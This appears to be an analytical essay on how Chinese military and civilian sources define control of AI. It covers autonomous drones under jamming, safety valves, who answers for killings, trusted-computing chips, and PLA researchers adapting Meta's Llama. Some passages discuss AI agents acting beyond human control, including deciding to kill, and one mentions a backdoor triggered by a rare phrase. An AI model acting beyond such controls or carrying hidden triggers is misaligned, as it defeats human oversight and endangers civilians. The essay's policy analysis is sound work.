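Kong and colleagues also warn that officers who rely on agents may lose their own skills, and that an army's fighting power could fall suddenly and steeply if its intelligent systems failed. They treat this dependence as a separate risk, but it also affects control. A commander who can't fight without the agents will hesitate to switch them off, even when they are behaving strangely and the switch works.

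They recommend that developers build safety into the whole research and development process, from algorithms to system architecture and hardware, and install several safety valves (安全阀门) and emergency mechanisms. They also want the military to write an ethical code that sets clear red lines and states who is responsible for what, and officers to keep training their own command skills. Elsewhere, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) consider similar measures in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, including meaningful human control, limits on design and oversight throughout a system's life.

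Kong and colleagues don't describe any of the valves. The value of having several depends on what each one needs to work. If a drone has three valves and each fails independently on one flight in 100, all three will fail together on one flight in a million. But if all three are radio commands and the enemy jams the radio on one flight in 20, all three will fail together on at least one flight in 20, and adding a fourth radio command wouldn't help. A useful set would include different kinds of valves, such as a radio command, an onboard timer and a fuel load too small to reach the nearest town.

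### Agents that keep learning and act independently

The wish for agents that evolve in combat is the most serious problem for these remedies. Kong and colleagues want safety throughout development, but an agent that improves its algorithms in battle keeps changing after development ends. They partly recognize this, writing that evolution makes the agents' features harder to pin down. But they treat it as a difficulty in defining the agents, and return to unpredictability only when discussing autonomy.

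Developers could keep the agent's software fixed during each mission, collect its experience afterwards, and test the new version before anyone uses it. This would preserve control but slow adaptation, because an enemy who changed tactics might face the old software until the next day or the next week. Developers could instead let the agent learn during the mission but put the valves in a separate unit that its learning can't alter. A fixed boundary in such a unit can keep a drone out of a city, but the drone could still learn to mistake ambulances for army trucks within the permitted area.

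A second difficulty is that human control conflicts with the wish for speed. The article describes a future in which machines do much of the observing and judging, so that armies respond in real time and a time advantage becomes decisive. It also calls for an architecture with "the human in the loop and intelligent support" (人在回路、智能支撑). If a person must approve every shot, much of the time advantage disappears. Kong and colleagues sensibly propose specifying which steps people lead and which steps agents complete alone, but they don't say which group includes the decision to fire.

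One sentence suggests that the decision to kill could be left to the machine. In discussing ethics, they ask who should bear responsibility "when" (当) an agent autonomously decides to kill. They don't propose to forbid such decisions, though one of their unspecified red lines might. "In the loop" in their article therefore seems to mean that people keep a place somewhere in the system, which is weaker than the usual English meaning. They also write that ignoring the risks won't do, but that giving up eating for fear of choking would be even worse. The phrase is a stock idiom and therefore weak evidence of their views, but it is consistent with their wanting the agents built.

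### When the enemy jams the link

Chinese soldiers already practise against drones that jamming doesn't stop. In *用好AI为战斗力赋能* ("Using AI to add fighting power"), a PLA Daily report of October 2026, Zhang Kejin, Li and Mao describe a simulated battle at a brigade of the Rocket Force, the branch that operates China's land-based missiles. An unidentified aircraft approaches at an altitude of 1,000 metres. The brigade tries to jam its link, but the exercise directors reply that the aircraft can resist jamming and is still coming. A crew aims a weapon at the aircraft as its distance falls from five kilometres to three and then one.

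An army would like its drones to be hard to stop. But if jamming cuts the link to an armed Chinese drone on its way to a target that an officer has approved, the drone's software must follow a rule that somebody chose before take-off.

| Rule | What the army keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and land | Certainty that nothing fires without a person | The mission, and probably the drone, which the enemy can collect and study |
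| Return to base | The same certainty, and usually the drone | The mission, since any jammer that reaches the drone can turn it back |
| Continue | The mission, within the limits set beforehand | The ability to supervise, interrupt or stop the drone |

Circling until the link comes back only postpones the choice, because the fuel will run out. Returning is harder if the enemy has also jammed satellite navigation.

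A drone that stops or returns when it loses contact satisfies Kong and colleagues' demand that an agent's behaviour always stay within a controllable range. But it gives up the ability to act independently in a complex battle that distinguishes their agents from ordinary weapons. It also makes defence easy for the enemy, because one jammer could turn back a whole swarm. A drone that continues keeps its independence, but an officer who learns two minutes later that the "command post" is a field hospital has no way to call off the attack.

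Other PLA Daily authors lean towards continuing. An article in PLA Daily (2023) on teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles said that current uncrewed platforms had too little autonomy for an intense, fast-changing fight, and that leaving them entirely under the control of people in the crewed vehicles was a problem. It proposed that they carry out orders with relative autonomy, given a starting state, an end state and constraints on what happens in between. Zhang and Meng hope for drones and other "nodes" that don't wait passively for orders. If the enemy hits a command post, the remaining nodes would keep up a basic cycle of observing and judging by sharing information with one another, though jamming may cut those links too. Zhang and Meng don't say that the surviving nodes should decide to fire.

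The constraints in the 2023 article suggest that the best available compromise is to rely on limits when supervision fails. For example, the officer's approval could expire after a set time. Suppose that in each minute there is a 1 per cent chance that an approved target will stop being a proper one, because the vehicle drives off or civilians gather around it. About 95 per cent of approvals are still good after five minutes, 74 per cent after half an hour, and only 30 per cent after two hours. A rule that lets a jammed drone continue for five minutes and then sends it home would allow most short missions to be completed at a small risk. The permitted time could be longer for a runway, which doesn't move, and a drone that only takes photographs could continue all day.

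Under such a rule, "controllable" means that people set the limits in advance, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. Kong and colleagues could accept this meaning without contradicting themselves. But this kind of control depends heavily on the drone's ability to recognize its target, and it suits their learning agents badly, because the officers who set the limits need to know how the drone will behave within them.

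### Who answers for the killing

The demand that someone be held responsible for what a weapon does is separate from the demand that humans control it. An army could have perfect control over a drone and never hold anyone to account for a massacre the drone carried out. It could also lose all control of a drone and still hold the officer who launched it responsible, much as the law in many places holds the owner of a dangerous animal liable for its bite.

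Kong and colleagues think that autonomous decisions blur moral responsibility. They say that to win future wars, an army must settle who is responsible when an agent decides to kill. They propose a "mechanism for dividing responsibility between people and machines" (人机责任划分机制), with clear boundaries for everyone concerned.

Taken literally, Kong and colleagues' proposal to divide responsibility between people and machines would make matters worse. Nobody can punish a machine, and a machine can't compensate a family or resign. If a commission found the software 40 per cent responsible for a death, no one would answer for that 40 per cent. PLA Daily's December article on command skill says instead that bearing ultimate responsibility belongs to human wisdom, not to algorithms. The two positions are compatible if we read Kong and colleagues more charitably, as meaning that the military would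 divide tasks between people and machines, and divide responsibility for the machines' tasks among people.

Dividing responsibility is hard. Suppose a drone whose control link is jammed continues its mission and destroys a bus that it classified as an army truck. The developer should be held responsible if its team knew that the recogniser confused buses with trucks and said nothing. If nobody tested it on buses, more of the blame falls on the official who approved it for use. A commander who sent it to a road full of buses, knowing that the tests covered only open desert, is more to blame than either. The operator, who had no link to the drone, may have done nothing wrong. If everyone took reasonable care, the state can still pay compensation, but punishing an individual would be unjust.

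Predictability also affects responsibility. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China joined in 1983, a superior can be responsible for a subordinate's war crime if the superior had information that should have made it foreseeable and didn't take feasible steps to prevent it. A drone isn't a subordinate in this sense, but the principle that people answer for what they could have foreseen is widely shared. If Kong and colleagues are right that autonomy makes behaviour less predictable, it also gives everyone in the chain a better excuse. An army can limit such excuses by requiring an officer to justify the decision to deploy an unpredictable weapon.

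The rules would have to be set before the strike. The headline of PLA Daily's October article, "Military rules before algorithms", has the order right. The article argues from fighting power, on the ground that technical superiority doesn't turn into combat capability by itself. But the order matters even more for responsibility, because it would be unfair to blame an officer for breaking a rule that didn't exist yet.

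It is doubtful that rules can stay ahead, even by the newspaper's own account. Another PLA Daily article that month, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization"), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances, once in military use, change the way armies fight almost by force and often against the commander's will. In a comment printed with the report on the Rocket Force, Zhang Kejin agrees that the compelling force of advanced technology has never depended on what people want. If so, commanders may end up using agents before deciding how to divide responsibility.

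### The records an answer needs

An investigation of the bus would depend on traceability (可追溯), and so on what the army had recorded. The sensor pictures and the software's output show what the drone registered and how it classified the bus. These aren't enough to find who is responsible. For that, the investigators also need:

- the order, the limits in force and the name of the officer who approved them
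- the test report for that version of the software, and any later updates
- the times at which the link failed and returned
- the warnings on the operator's screen, and what the operator did about them

The army can keep everything on this list at the base, where it would survive the loss of the drone. The pictures are harder to preserve, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own recorder, and a jammed drone can't send its pictures home. The last few minutes, which matter most, would be missing. A recorder tough enough to survive the explosion would help investigators, but the enemy might reach it first and learn how the drone recognizes targets. Strong encryption would reduce that risk. Because of the gap in the record, an army could also choose to use jammed drones only against targets about which there is little doubt.

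Agents that learn require more extensive records. Investigators would need a copy of the software as it was at the moment of attack, as they would for a radar that learns in combat. If the drones in a swarm share what they learn, investigators would also need the messages that changed the software. An army that can't store all of this should limit how much the swarm learns.

Detailed records also let superiors watch their own officers. The Rocket Force brigade's training system analyses data to show which crew reacted slowly and where coordination failed, replacing scores based partly on impressions. A company commander told the reporters that weak points could no longer be hidden. The same kind of log, kept in war, could protect an operator who did everything right. But a unit could be tempted to tamper with its log, so somebody outside the unit should keep a copy.

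### The defence ministry's wording

China's official position is firmer about human control than the August article, at least in English. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about American demands that technology companies allow the US military unrestricted use of AI, and about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, objected to letting AI influence decisions in war too much and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He argued that these practices erode ethical restraint and responsibility and could lead to a loss of control over the technology, and he referred to the film *The Terminator*.

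The Chinese text then calls for military uses of AI to be led by people (由人主导). The ministry's English version adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", a clause with no counterpart in the Chinese. The ministry had used similar words in Chinese in November 2023, when its spokesman Wu Qian mentioned China's position papers at the United Nations and called for ensuring that the weapon systems concerned were "always" (永远) under human control. The English version of his remarks used "absolute human control" instead.

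The missing clause could reflect a change of policy or a translator's use of a familiar phrase, and two answers at press conferences aren't enough to tell which. But the two wordings do differ in meaning. "Led by people" could describe a war in which commanders choose the aims and machines choose many of the targets. "Under human control" suggests a larger human role, although it doesn't specify whether people must be able to intervene or need only set limits, and the word "relevant" leaves open which weapons are covered.

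Jiang's objection to algorithms with power over life and death is also hard to reconcile with Kong and colleagues' agent that autonomously decides to kill. A defender could reply that the commander who set the agent's limits made the real decision. That reply works for a drone permitted to hit one truck within five minutes, but it is much less convincing for a swarm permitted to attack anything it classifies as hostile across a province.

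A clearer rule is possible for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on the broader question of acceptable uses of AI in national security. Any promise to keep human control over ordinary weapons would be difficult to verify, because a drone that waits for approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

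### The promise to commanders

According to Lim, PLA Daily has also reassured PLA officers that machines may sort data, draft options and save time, but final authority and responsibility stay with the human commander. He searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. The number that explicitly gave the commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

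Lim thinks the army may no longer be able to keep this promise, because it is running out of experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Five of the six men whom Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's desire to keep control of an army whose competence he doesn't fully trust, and thinks Xi hopes that machines will make up for the commanders he removes.

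The counts are weaker evidence of growing insistence than they look. PLA Daily's articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the promise went from about 4.7 to 6.1 per 100 articles. Most of the 3.4-fold increase in the promise came from the newspaper writing more about AI in command, as articles linking the two roughly tripled. A keyword search also doesn't measure how strong a commitment is. Lim counts "human-in-the-loop" as an affirmation of the commander's authority, so Kong and colleagues' article would qualify even though its agents decide to kill. He claims only that the counts show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way. He takes the repetition as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, whatever its officers privately believe.

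His claim that the purges and the interest in AI are parts of one problem is harder to establish. Xi was already calling for faster intelligentization in 2017, and the United States is adopting military AI without having purged its high command on this scale. Competition between the two countries would explain most of China's interest in AI even if Xi trusted all his generals. The purges also concern the top of the army, while a brigade's officers decide which drones to launch. Losing two generals in Beijing doesn't make those officers less able to judge a target.

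Lim's argument is stronger for campaign planning. An inexperienced commander can formally keep the promise by signing every order, but is less able to notice when a machine's plan is bad. Some senior officers may also want to hand over more than the promise allows. InternetUA reported in August that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian had proposed in an article that AI automate decision-making in real time. If the people at the top can't judge such a system's plans, their final authority won't be much of a check.

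### The Party's interest in control

The Communist Party has its own reason to keep people in charge of weapons, since its power rests partly on commanding the army. In April 2026, an article on the army in a newspaper published by China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) repeated the demand that the gun always be in the hands of people who are loyal to the Party and reliable. An official explanation of the rules on Party building in the military, translated by CSIS, calls Party building the key to all military work. In *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*, two Taiwanese officers, Chen and Chuang (2021), describe how the Party sets up political organs to supervise the army. The regulations they examine also uphold the system under which the chairman of the Central Military Commission, now Xi, has overall command.

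These arrangements work through people. The April article says that Party organizations follow the army wherever its missions go, and gives the example of naval escorts off Somalia, which sail with a temporary Party committee. The Party can form a committee within a ship's crew and end the career of an officer who disobeys, but it cannot control a swarm of drones in either way. Because the Party cares so much about who controls the army, it has good reason to be wary of weapons that choose their own targets.

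This motive is plausible but inferred. The Party texts just quoted are about people and organizations, not autonomous weapons. Kong and colleagues never mention the Party's leadership as a reason for control. Lim, who searched for the theme of Party control, found the newspaper's case for human command "strikingly professional rather than political". Authors may leave out the political reason because every reader knows it, or because the professional reason is enough.

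The Party could also have reasons to prefer machines. A drone doesn't take bribes, join a faction or hesitate when ordered to fire on a crowd. Networked weapons could let leaders in Beijing bypass generals they distrust and direct strikes themselves. But Zhang and Meng's nodes, which carry on after the enemy has hit their command post, would be outside Beijing's control at a dangerous moment in a war. Leaders would also depend on the loyalty of the engineers who write the software and the technicians who update it, since a few of them could change how thousands of weapons behave. Domestic control of core technology, which Kong and colleagues demand, would keep foreign suppliers from having that power, but not Chinese ones.

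## Controllable in the second sense: freedom from foreign technology

Domestic control of technology (自主可控) means that no foreign government or supplier can cut the technology off, secretly alter it or spy through it. For example, a government could ban the export of a chip, and a supplier could alter a program through an update or leave a hidden channel in it that sends data abroad. Such interference can affect a weapon that otherwise works perfectly, whereas human control is meant for a weapon that goes wrong by itself.

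Kong and colleagues make both demands in separate parts of their August article on military agents and propose separate remedies for them. The last row of the table adds a possible test of each demand.

| | Domestic control (自主可控) | Behaviour within a controllable range (可控范围) |
|---|---|---|
| What people must control | Algorithm frameworks, chip design, basic software | What the agent does in battle |
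| Source of danger | Dependence on others for key technology | The agent's own misjudgement |
| Remedy | More research, substitutes, means of hitting back | Safety throughout development, several safety valves |
| Possible test | Can production continue after an embargo? | Does the agent stop when an officer orders it to? |

The phrase "means of hitting back" (反制手段) only makes sense in a dispute between states. The call for substitutes (替代能力) does not rule out foreign parts, since an army with a tested replacement in store could go on using them. Kong and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on one technical route could lock the army into it and hold back new ideas. They mention this as a risk of depending on agents, but it applies equally to an army with a single Chinese supplier.

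### How trusted computing checks a machine

An older Chinese tradition links trustworthiness to domestic origin much more directly. Trusted computing (可信计算) uses hardware to check that nobody has altered a computer's software before it runs. Shen Changxiang, Zhang Huanguo and colleagues (2007), in *信息安全综述* ("A survey of information security"), trace the idea to criteria that the US Department of Defense issued in 1983. IBM, HP, Intel, Microsoft and others formed an industry alliance around trusted computing in 1999. The survey notes that different schools abroad speak of "trusted", "trustworthy" and "dependable" computing, and it uses the one Chinese term for all three. The difference matters in English because a trusted part is one that the system relies on, whether or not it is trustworthy.

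The check depends on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short number, its fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody should be able to construct two files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 Wang Xiaoyun of Shandong University showed how to construct such pairs for several functions in international use, so the choice of function is important.

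In the current Chinese design, a separate chip called the trusted platform control module carries out the first check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *基于TPCM可信根的双体系可信终端计算架构* ("A dual-system trusted terminal architecture"), describe how it starts a computer, and openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, the documentation of a Chinese operating system, gives the later stages. Together they amount to this:

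1. Administrators store the fingerprint of each approved program as a reference value.
2. When somebody switches the computer on, the control chip gets power before the main processor does.
3. The chip takes the fingerprint of the startup firmware and compares it with the reference value.
4. If they match, the chip lets the processor start. Each program then has to pass the same comparison before it runs, from the boot loader to the core of the operating system.
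5. While the computer is running, a monitoring program sends the chip further code and data to check.

The computer also needs a record of these measurements that malicious software can't rewrite. The technical documents for Kunpeng, a Chinese line of servers, describe the standard method. The security chip appends each new fingerprint to the value in its register, takes the fingerprint of the combination, and stores the result as the new value. A program that loads later can add to the record but can't remove its own entry or restore an earlier value.

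Nothing checks the first link, which engineers call the root of trust. The 2007 survey relies on physical security and good management to protect it. It also says that China's trusted computers must use Chinese root chips, and that those chips must use Chinese ciphers. The best technical argument for domestic control is that whoever builds the root could make every later check report success. But a Chinese root would also go unchecked, so the army would have to trust its Chinese maker instead of a foreign one.

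Chinese engineers have also changed the design. According to *一种新的可信平台控制模块设计方案* ("A novel design of trusted platform control module"), the international version puts the starting point of measurement in the firmware, where an attacker might tamper with it, and treats the security chip as a subordinate device. The Chinese version moves the starting point into the chip and makes the chip the controlling device.

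*The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses "control" in yet another sense. It says that its system can measure and control the whole process "without human intervention", meaning that one part of a machine controls another and people only set the policy. It also describes the chip as an "autonomous and controllable" node, again using the misleading translation of 自主可控.

A chip that can withhold power can also disable a weapon at the wrong moment. If a worn-out memory cell corrupts one file in a radar, the chip might prevent the radar from starting during an air raid. An override would solve this, but an intruder could target it. The 2007 survey identified the general problem and criticized designers for having hardly begun to combine security with fault tolerance.

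### Shen Changxiang and other military researchers

Shen was at the Naval Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing when the 2007 survey appeared. He is its first author, but according to a note, Zhang Huanguo of Wuhan University wrote the part on trusted computing and Shen finalized the text. The survey credits a company, Wuhan Ruida, and Wuhan University with the project that led to China's first home-grown trusted platform, and doesn't present the field as a military invention. The project began in 2000 and passed an official review in 2004, and the platform was used in government, banks and the military. Also in 2004, an office of the PLA's cryptography committee supported the field's first national conference.

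Sichuan University, where Shen supervises students, lists a navy honour, a 1996 prize from the armed forces and a secure telegraph network among his military achievements. It says his results are widely used throughout the military, though a university's profile of its own professor is not a neutral source. Other researchers at the naval institute continued the work. Zhou Jie's *可信网络连接架构及关键技术研究* (2016) extended the checks to network connections, and Zheng Zhirong's *虚拟计算平台可信平台模块构建技术研究* (2016) extended them to virtual machines, which share one physical computer.

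By 2017 the National University of Defense Technology was helping to run the national conference. The organizers' report lists Wang Huaimin, a vice-president of the university, as chair and Shen as honorary chair. One session was about "autonomous and controllable" information technology, and a researcher from the university spoke about Feiteng, a Chinese processor.

Beijing University of Technology credits Shen's team with a series of national standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021), the standard for the control module, lists two of Shen's co-authors from his 2025 paper among its main drafters, but not Shen himself. He is best described as the field's senior promoter and one of its main designers. The texts don't support calling trusted computing his invention or the navy's.

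### How far this meaning carries over to AI

Chinese writers certainly now apply the word to the computers that run AI. Wu Qingbo, Wu Fuhui and colleagues (2026), in *AIOS综述*, survey "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) operating systems built for AI. They include staff of Kylin Software, which makes a Chinese operating system, and a researcher from the National University of Defense Technology.

A trustworthy platform is still different from a trustworthy network. *机密计算保障人工智能系统安全研究报告* (2025) ("Research report on confidential computing for AI system security") lists doubts about the platform under system security, along with attacks on memory and storage, and lack of explainability under algorithm security, along with adversarial attacks and bias.

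The old check can also be useful for the new weapons, because a network's weights are a file. A control chip could confirm that the weights in a drone are the ones that passed the tests and that nobody has swapped them in a depot. But the tank recogniser that had learned to detect snow would pass the check, since its weights are the ones its developers approved. The check would also miss an inflatable decoy, because a decoy doesn't alter any file.

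The international industry group defines a thing as trusted if it always behaves as expected towards the expected goal, which would be an excellent standard for a weapon. From the start, however, the startup check has measured only whether the software is the approved version. The 2007 survey says that the check covers the system only as it stood at startup, and that nobody in China or abroad could yet fully measure whether running software deserved trust. The official definition has since become more ambitious. A document on 全国团体标准信息平台, the national platform for industry associations' standards, quotes a 2019 standard under which "dynamic measurement" assesses the security of a system's behaviour as well as its integrity. An inspector can check ordinary software against a list of forbidden actions, such as changing a protected file, but no such list can settle whether a drone was right to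 classify a vehicle as a tank.

Weapons that learn in combat fit this tradition worst. Kong and colleagues want agents that improve themselves, but each improvement changes an agent's weights, so their fingerprint no longer matches. If the army exempts the weights from the check, the chip will protect everything in the weapon except the part that makes its decisions. The chip could still protect a separate unit that holds the safety valves.

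### Where the two kinds of control meet

Domestic control of technology helps people control a weapon in some cases. If a foreign supplier has hidden a command in a drone's software that can ground it, officers don't control the drone. If the supplier stops providing repairs, the army can't fix faults that its own engineers have found. But most of what makes a neural network hard to control doesn't depend on which country made it.

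| Question | Chinese neural network | Foreign model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can a foreign state cut it off? | Not if its chips and software are Chinese too | Not the copy already downloaded, but perhaps later versions |
| Could a foreign developer have hidden something in it? | Unlikely | Yes |
| Can army engineers examine the weights and test it freely? | Only if the developer hands them over | Yes |
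| Can anyone read its reasons from the weights? | No | No |
| Can an officer stop the weapon? | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon |

An army can inspect a foreign model on its own computers more thoroughly than a Chinese company's model that it can reach only through an online service. Even then, testers could ask the foreign model a million questions and still miss a fault that its makers had designed to appear only in response to one rare phrase.

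Labels can also mislead. In 2016, Zhang Dawei, Shen and colleagues urged in *基于主动防御的网络安全基础设施可信技术保障体系* ("A trusted assurance system for network security infrastructure") that cooperation to localize security systems produce substantive localization, which suggests that they thought some of it was nominal. Even openEuler is a version of Linux, which programmers in many countries write. Chinese users can control openEuler because they can read and change its code, wherever it came from.

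### What researchers built on Llama

*大语言模型驱动的开源情报认知* ("Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition", 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model that answers questions on military subjects. Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and colleagues built it from LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights from the American company Meta, by training it further on about 100,000 records of dialogue that they collected online. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science and the other four at universities.

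They set out to solve the problem of severe hallucination, which made the models then in use too unreliable for intelligence work. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose model also built on Llama, using the BLEU and ROUGE measures. ChatBIT led by about 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. They concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

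The scores don't support that conclusion, because BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "The laboratory studies armed drones". The wrong answer "The laboratory studies armed ships" shares four of its five words and scores well, while a correct answer in different words, such as "It does research on UAVs with weapons", shares none. Training on military dialogue would probably raise the scores even if the model invented facts as often as before. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024) describes a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna didn't. This is better evidence because it concerns whether the answers were correct, but it covers only one question.

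Besides ChatBIT, Cheung describes researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC who used Llama 2 to set the general parameters for jamming an enemy radar, while a second program made the rapid adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for the jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

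The shortcomings Cheung lists concern Llama's training data and don't include its foreign origin. Llama had learned mostly from general texts, with little on military strategy, and from too little Chinese. Cheung cites a paper about policing for the first complaint, so it is weaker evidence of what soldiers thought. These researchers evidently thought that a foreign model they could alter was more useful than no model, despite the arguments in PLA Daily for keeping key technology in Chinese hands.

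They were also fairly safe from being cut off. Meta's licence forbids military use, but as The Decoder points out, the company has little control over a model after releasing it. They still depended on Meta's training of the model. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when describing low-rank adaptation, a method that needs relatively little computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small matrices beside them. A layer that turns 5,120 numbers into 5,120 others has about 26.2 million weights. Adding two matrices, one of 5,120 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,120, adds 81,920 weights, or about 0.3 per cent of the original number. Engineers who adapt a model this way can study and test all of it, but nearly everything in it still comes from training that Meta designed and carried out. They also have to wait for Meta, or turn to another developer, for a better base model.

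A Chinese base model would end that dependence, but not dependence on foreign technology lower in the stack. In *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* ("The security and development of China's high-density computing power"), Wang Zhihong, Gong and colleagues (2026) list supply-chain risks and an incomplete, highly dependent software layer among the main problems for large Chinese models. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* ("The development and challenges of China's military intelligentization"), Chai and Hsieh (2024), of Taiwan's defence research institute, count American technology restrictions among the reasons China can't soon overtake the United States in military AI.

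The two kinds of control can conflict. If an army replaces a foreign chip in a drone with a slower Chinese one, its engineers may have to shrink the neural network to fit. The chip supply is then more secure, but the drone may make more mistakes, so officers would have a greater need for a way to stop it.

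## How civilian white papers and national standards define the same words

Chinese civilian writing on AI uses the same words as military officers do, but for systems that drive cars, recommend films and answer questions. It also contains more definitions, because think tanks and standards committees want companies to be able to test products against them. The definitions vary in quality, and "controllable" in particular means different things in different documents.

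### From a Politburo session to the principles of 2019

In October 2018, at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, Xi Jinping called for watching for AI's potential risks and making sure that it was 安全、可靠、可控, meaning safe (or secure), reliable and controllable. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy, quotes his sentence in its preface. JD is an online retailer.

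Xi's three words describe AI as a whole. A government could keep AI controllable in this sense by licensing companies and banning products, even if nobody could stop a particular robot once it was moving.

"Trustworthy" (可信) has a more international history. Cheng and Peng (2023), in *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, write that China first put forward the idea at a G20 summit after Xi's speech. In June 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles that called for people-centred, trustworthy AI. But the same paper describes draft guidelines on trustworthy AI that a European Union expert group issued in December 2018, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to China's first use of the phrase.

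On 17 June 2019, a committee of experts set up by the office that carries out China's national AI plan issued *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) ("Governance principles for new-generation AI"). The eight principles are harmony, fairness, inclusiveness, privacy, safety and controllability (安全可控), shared responsibility, open collaboration and agile governance.

The fifth principle contains most of the words that officers now use. Under it, AI systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and gradually become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy (可信赖). They should also become more robust and more resistant to interference, a quality that Zeng and Zheng include in their military list. The principle doesn't define any of these words or set a level for them, so a company would be following it if its face recogniser improved but still performed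 badly.

Under the sixth principle, developers, users and the people affected by AI should all know their responsibilities, and people have a right to know about the risks. That right makes sense for a bank's customers, but an army can extend it to its own soldiers and hardly to the people it attacks.

### The white paper of 2021

CAICT and JD Explore Academy set out to put such principles into practice. They consider stability, explainability and fairness the main concerns about AI. Wang Yuntao (2023) argues more bluntly for practical methods in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of CAICT slides. Wang complains of "empty talk" about trustworthy AI, notes that it is hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems, and cites scholars who accuse companies of using principles as "moral whitewashing".

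The framework has five characteristics. The table matches them with methods from Wang Yuntao's version.

| Characteristic | Examples of methods |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable (可靠可控) | Protection against attacks, monitoring in operation, a design that lets a person take over |
| Transparent and explainable (透明可释) | Labels showing that a system uses AI, explanations of its purpose, functions and algorithms |
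| Data protection (数据保护) | Checks on how a company collects and stores data, differential privacy, federated learning |
| Clear responsibility (明确责任) | System logs, tests of traceability, a way to compensate victims |
| Diversity and inclusion (多元包容) | Varied training data, fairness tests, channels for complaints |

The English slides call the second characteristic "transparent and releasable", apparently because 释 can mean "release" as well as "explain". Someone who read only these slides might think CAICT wanted companies to publish their code.

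Differential privacy lets an organization learn about a group while hiding each member's answers. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 patients whether they smoke, and each patient secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads tell the truth. Those who get tails toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If 300 patients smoke, about 400 will say yes: 150 smokers telling the truth and 250 people whose second toss was heads. The hospital subtracts the 250 and doubles what remains to get 300, but it can't tell whether any particular yes was true. The random answers make the estimate less accurate, and with only 20 patients they would make it unreliable. When training a neural network, engineers add random noise to the calculations instead, which also reduces accuracy.

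In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without sharing their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central computer, which combines them.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the white paper, summarizes both methods as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. That is true only in a limited sense. A thief who breaks into the central computer will find no patient records, but the methods don't stop anyone from fooling the finished model. Federated learning also creates a new way to attack the model, because a dishonest participant can send in harmful changes.

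Fairness is harder to build in than it looks in the table. Cheng and Peng give the example of an insurer that charges men and women different premiums because women live longer. If a regulator forbids the use of sex as a factor, a model may still infer it from other data and set different premiums for women. They call this the unresponsiveness of the norm, meaning that the company obeys the rule but the discrimination continues. Their point also applies to safety rules, because a network may still be able to infer a removed input from those that are left.

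"Clear responsibility" combines two demands, which correspond to two definitions of accountability from international standards bodies, quoted in a glossary published by the Oregon Legislature. A system is accountable if people can trace an action to the one entity that performed it. In governance, accountability is the obligation of a person or organization to answer for what they did. A log can make actions traceable, but making someone answer for them requires a court, a regulator or at least a superior officer. Wang Yuntao's framework includes both logs and compensation, which is more than many lists of AI principles offer.

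### Four measures, but none for control

Wang Yuntao also briefly defines four "rulers" for judging trustworthiness, which he credits to a talk by the computer scientist Tao Dacheng. Stability is a system's ability to resist malicious attacks. Interpretability means that people can understand its decisions. Privacy protection means that the system can't reveal private information about individuals or groups, and fairness means that it treats all users fairly.

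The last of these definitions is circular, and the first is narrow because it leaves out failures that happen without an attack, such as a car swerving in heavy rain. Wang Yuntao gives a good example for stability, though. Researchers at the Chinese company RealAI reportedly unlocked 19 phones by wearing glasses with a special pattern, a wearable adversarial sample that fooled the phones' face recognition.

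None of the four measures covers controllability, although the word appears in the title of the framework's first characteristic. The closest item is about letting a person take over, but it describes a design feature and includes no test of how well that feature works. A useful test would have to measure, for example, how often people notice that they should take over and how long they need to do so.

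Control does appear on the slides as a worry. Wang Yuntao cites Chinese news statistics according to which "loss of control" caused more than 90 per cent of Tesla accidents, and he presents this as a reason to doubt driver-assistance systems. The figure can't support that conclusion because it doesn't show how often the software was to blame. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal may also report that the car went out of control.

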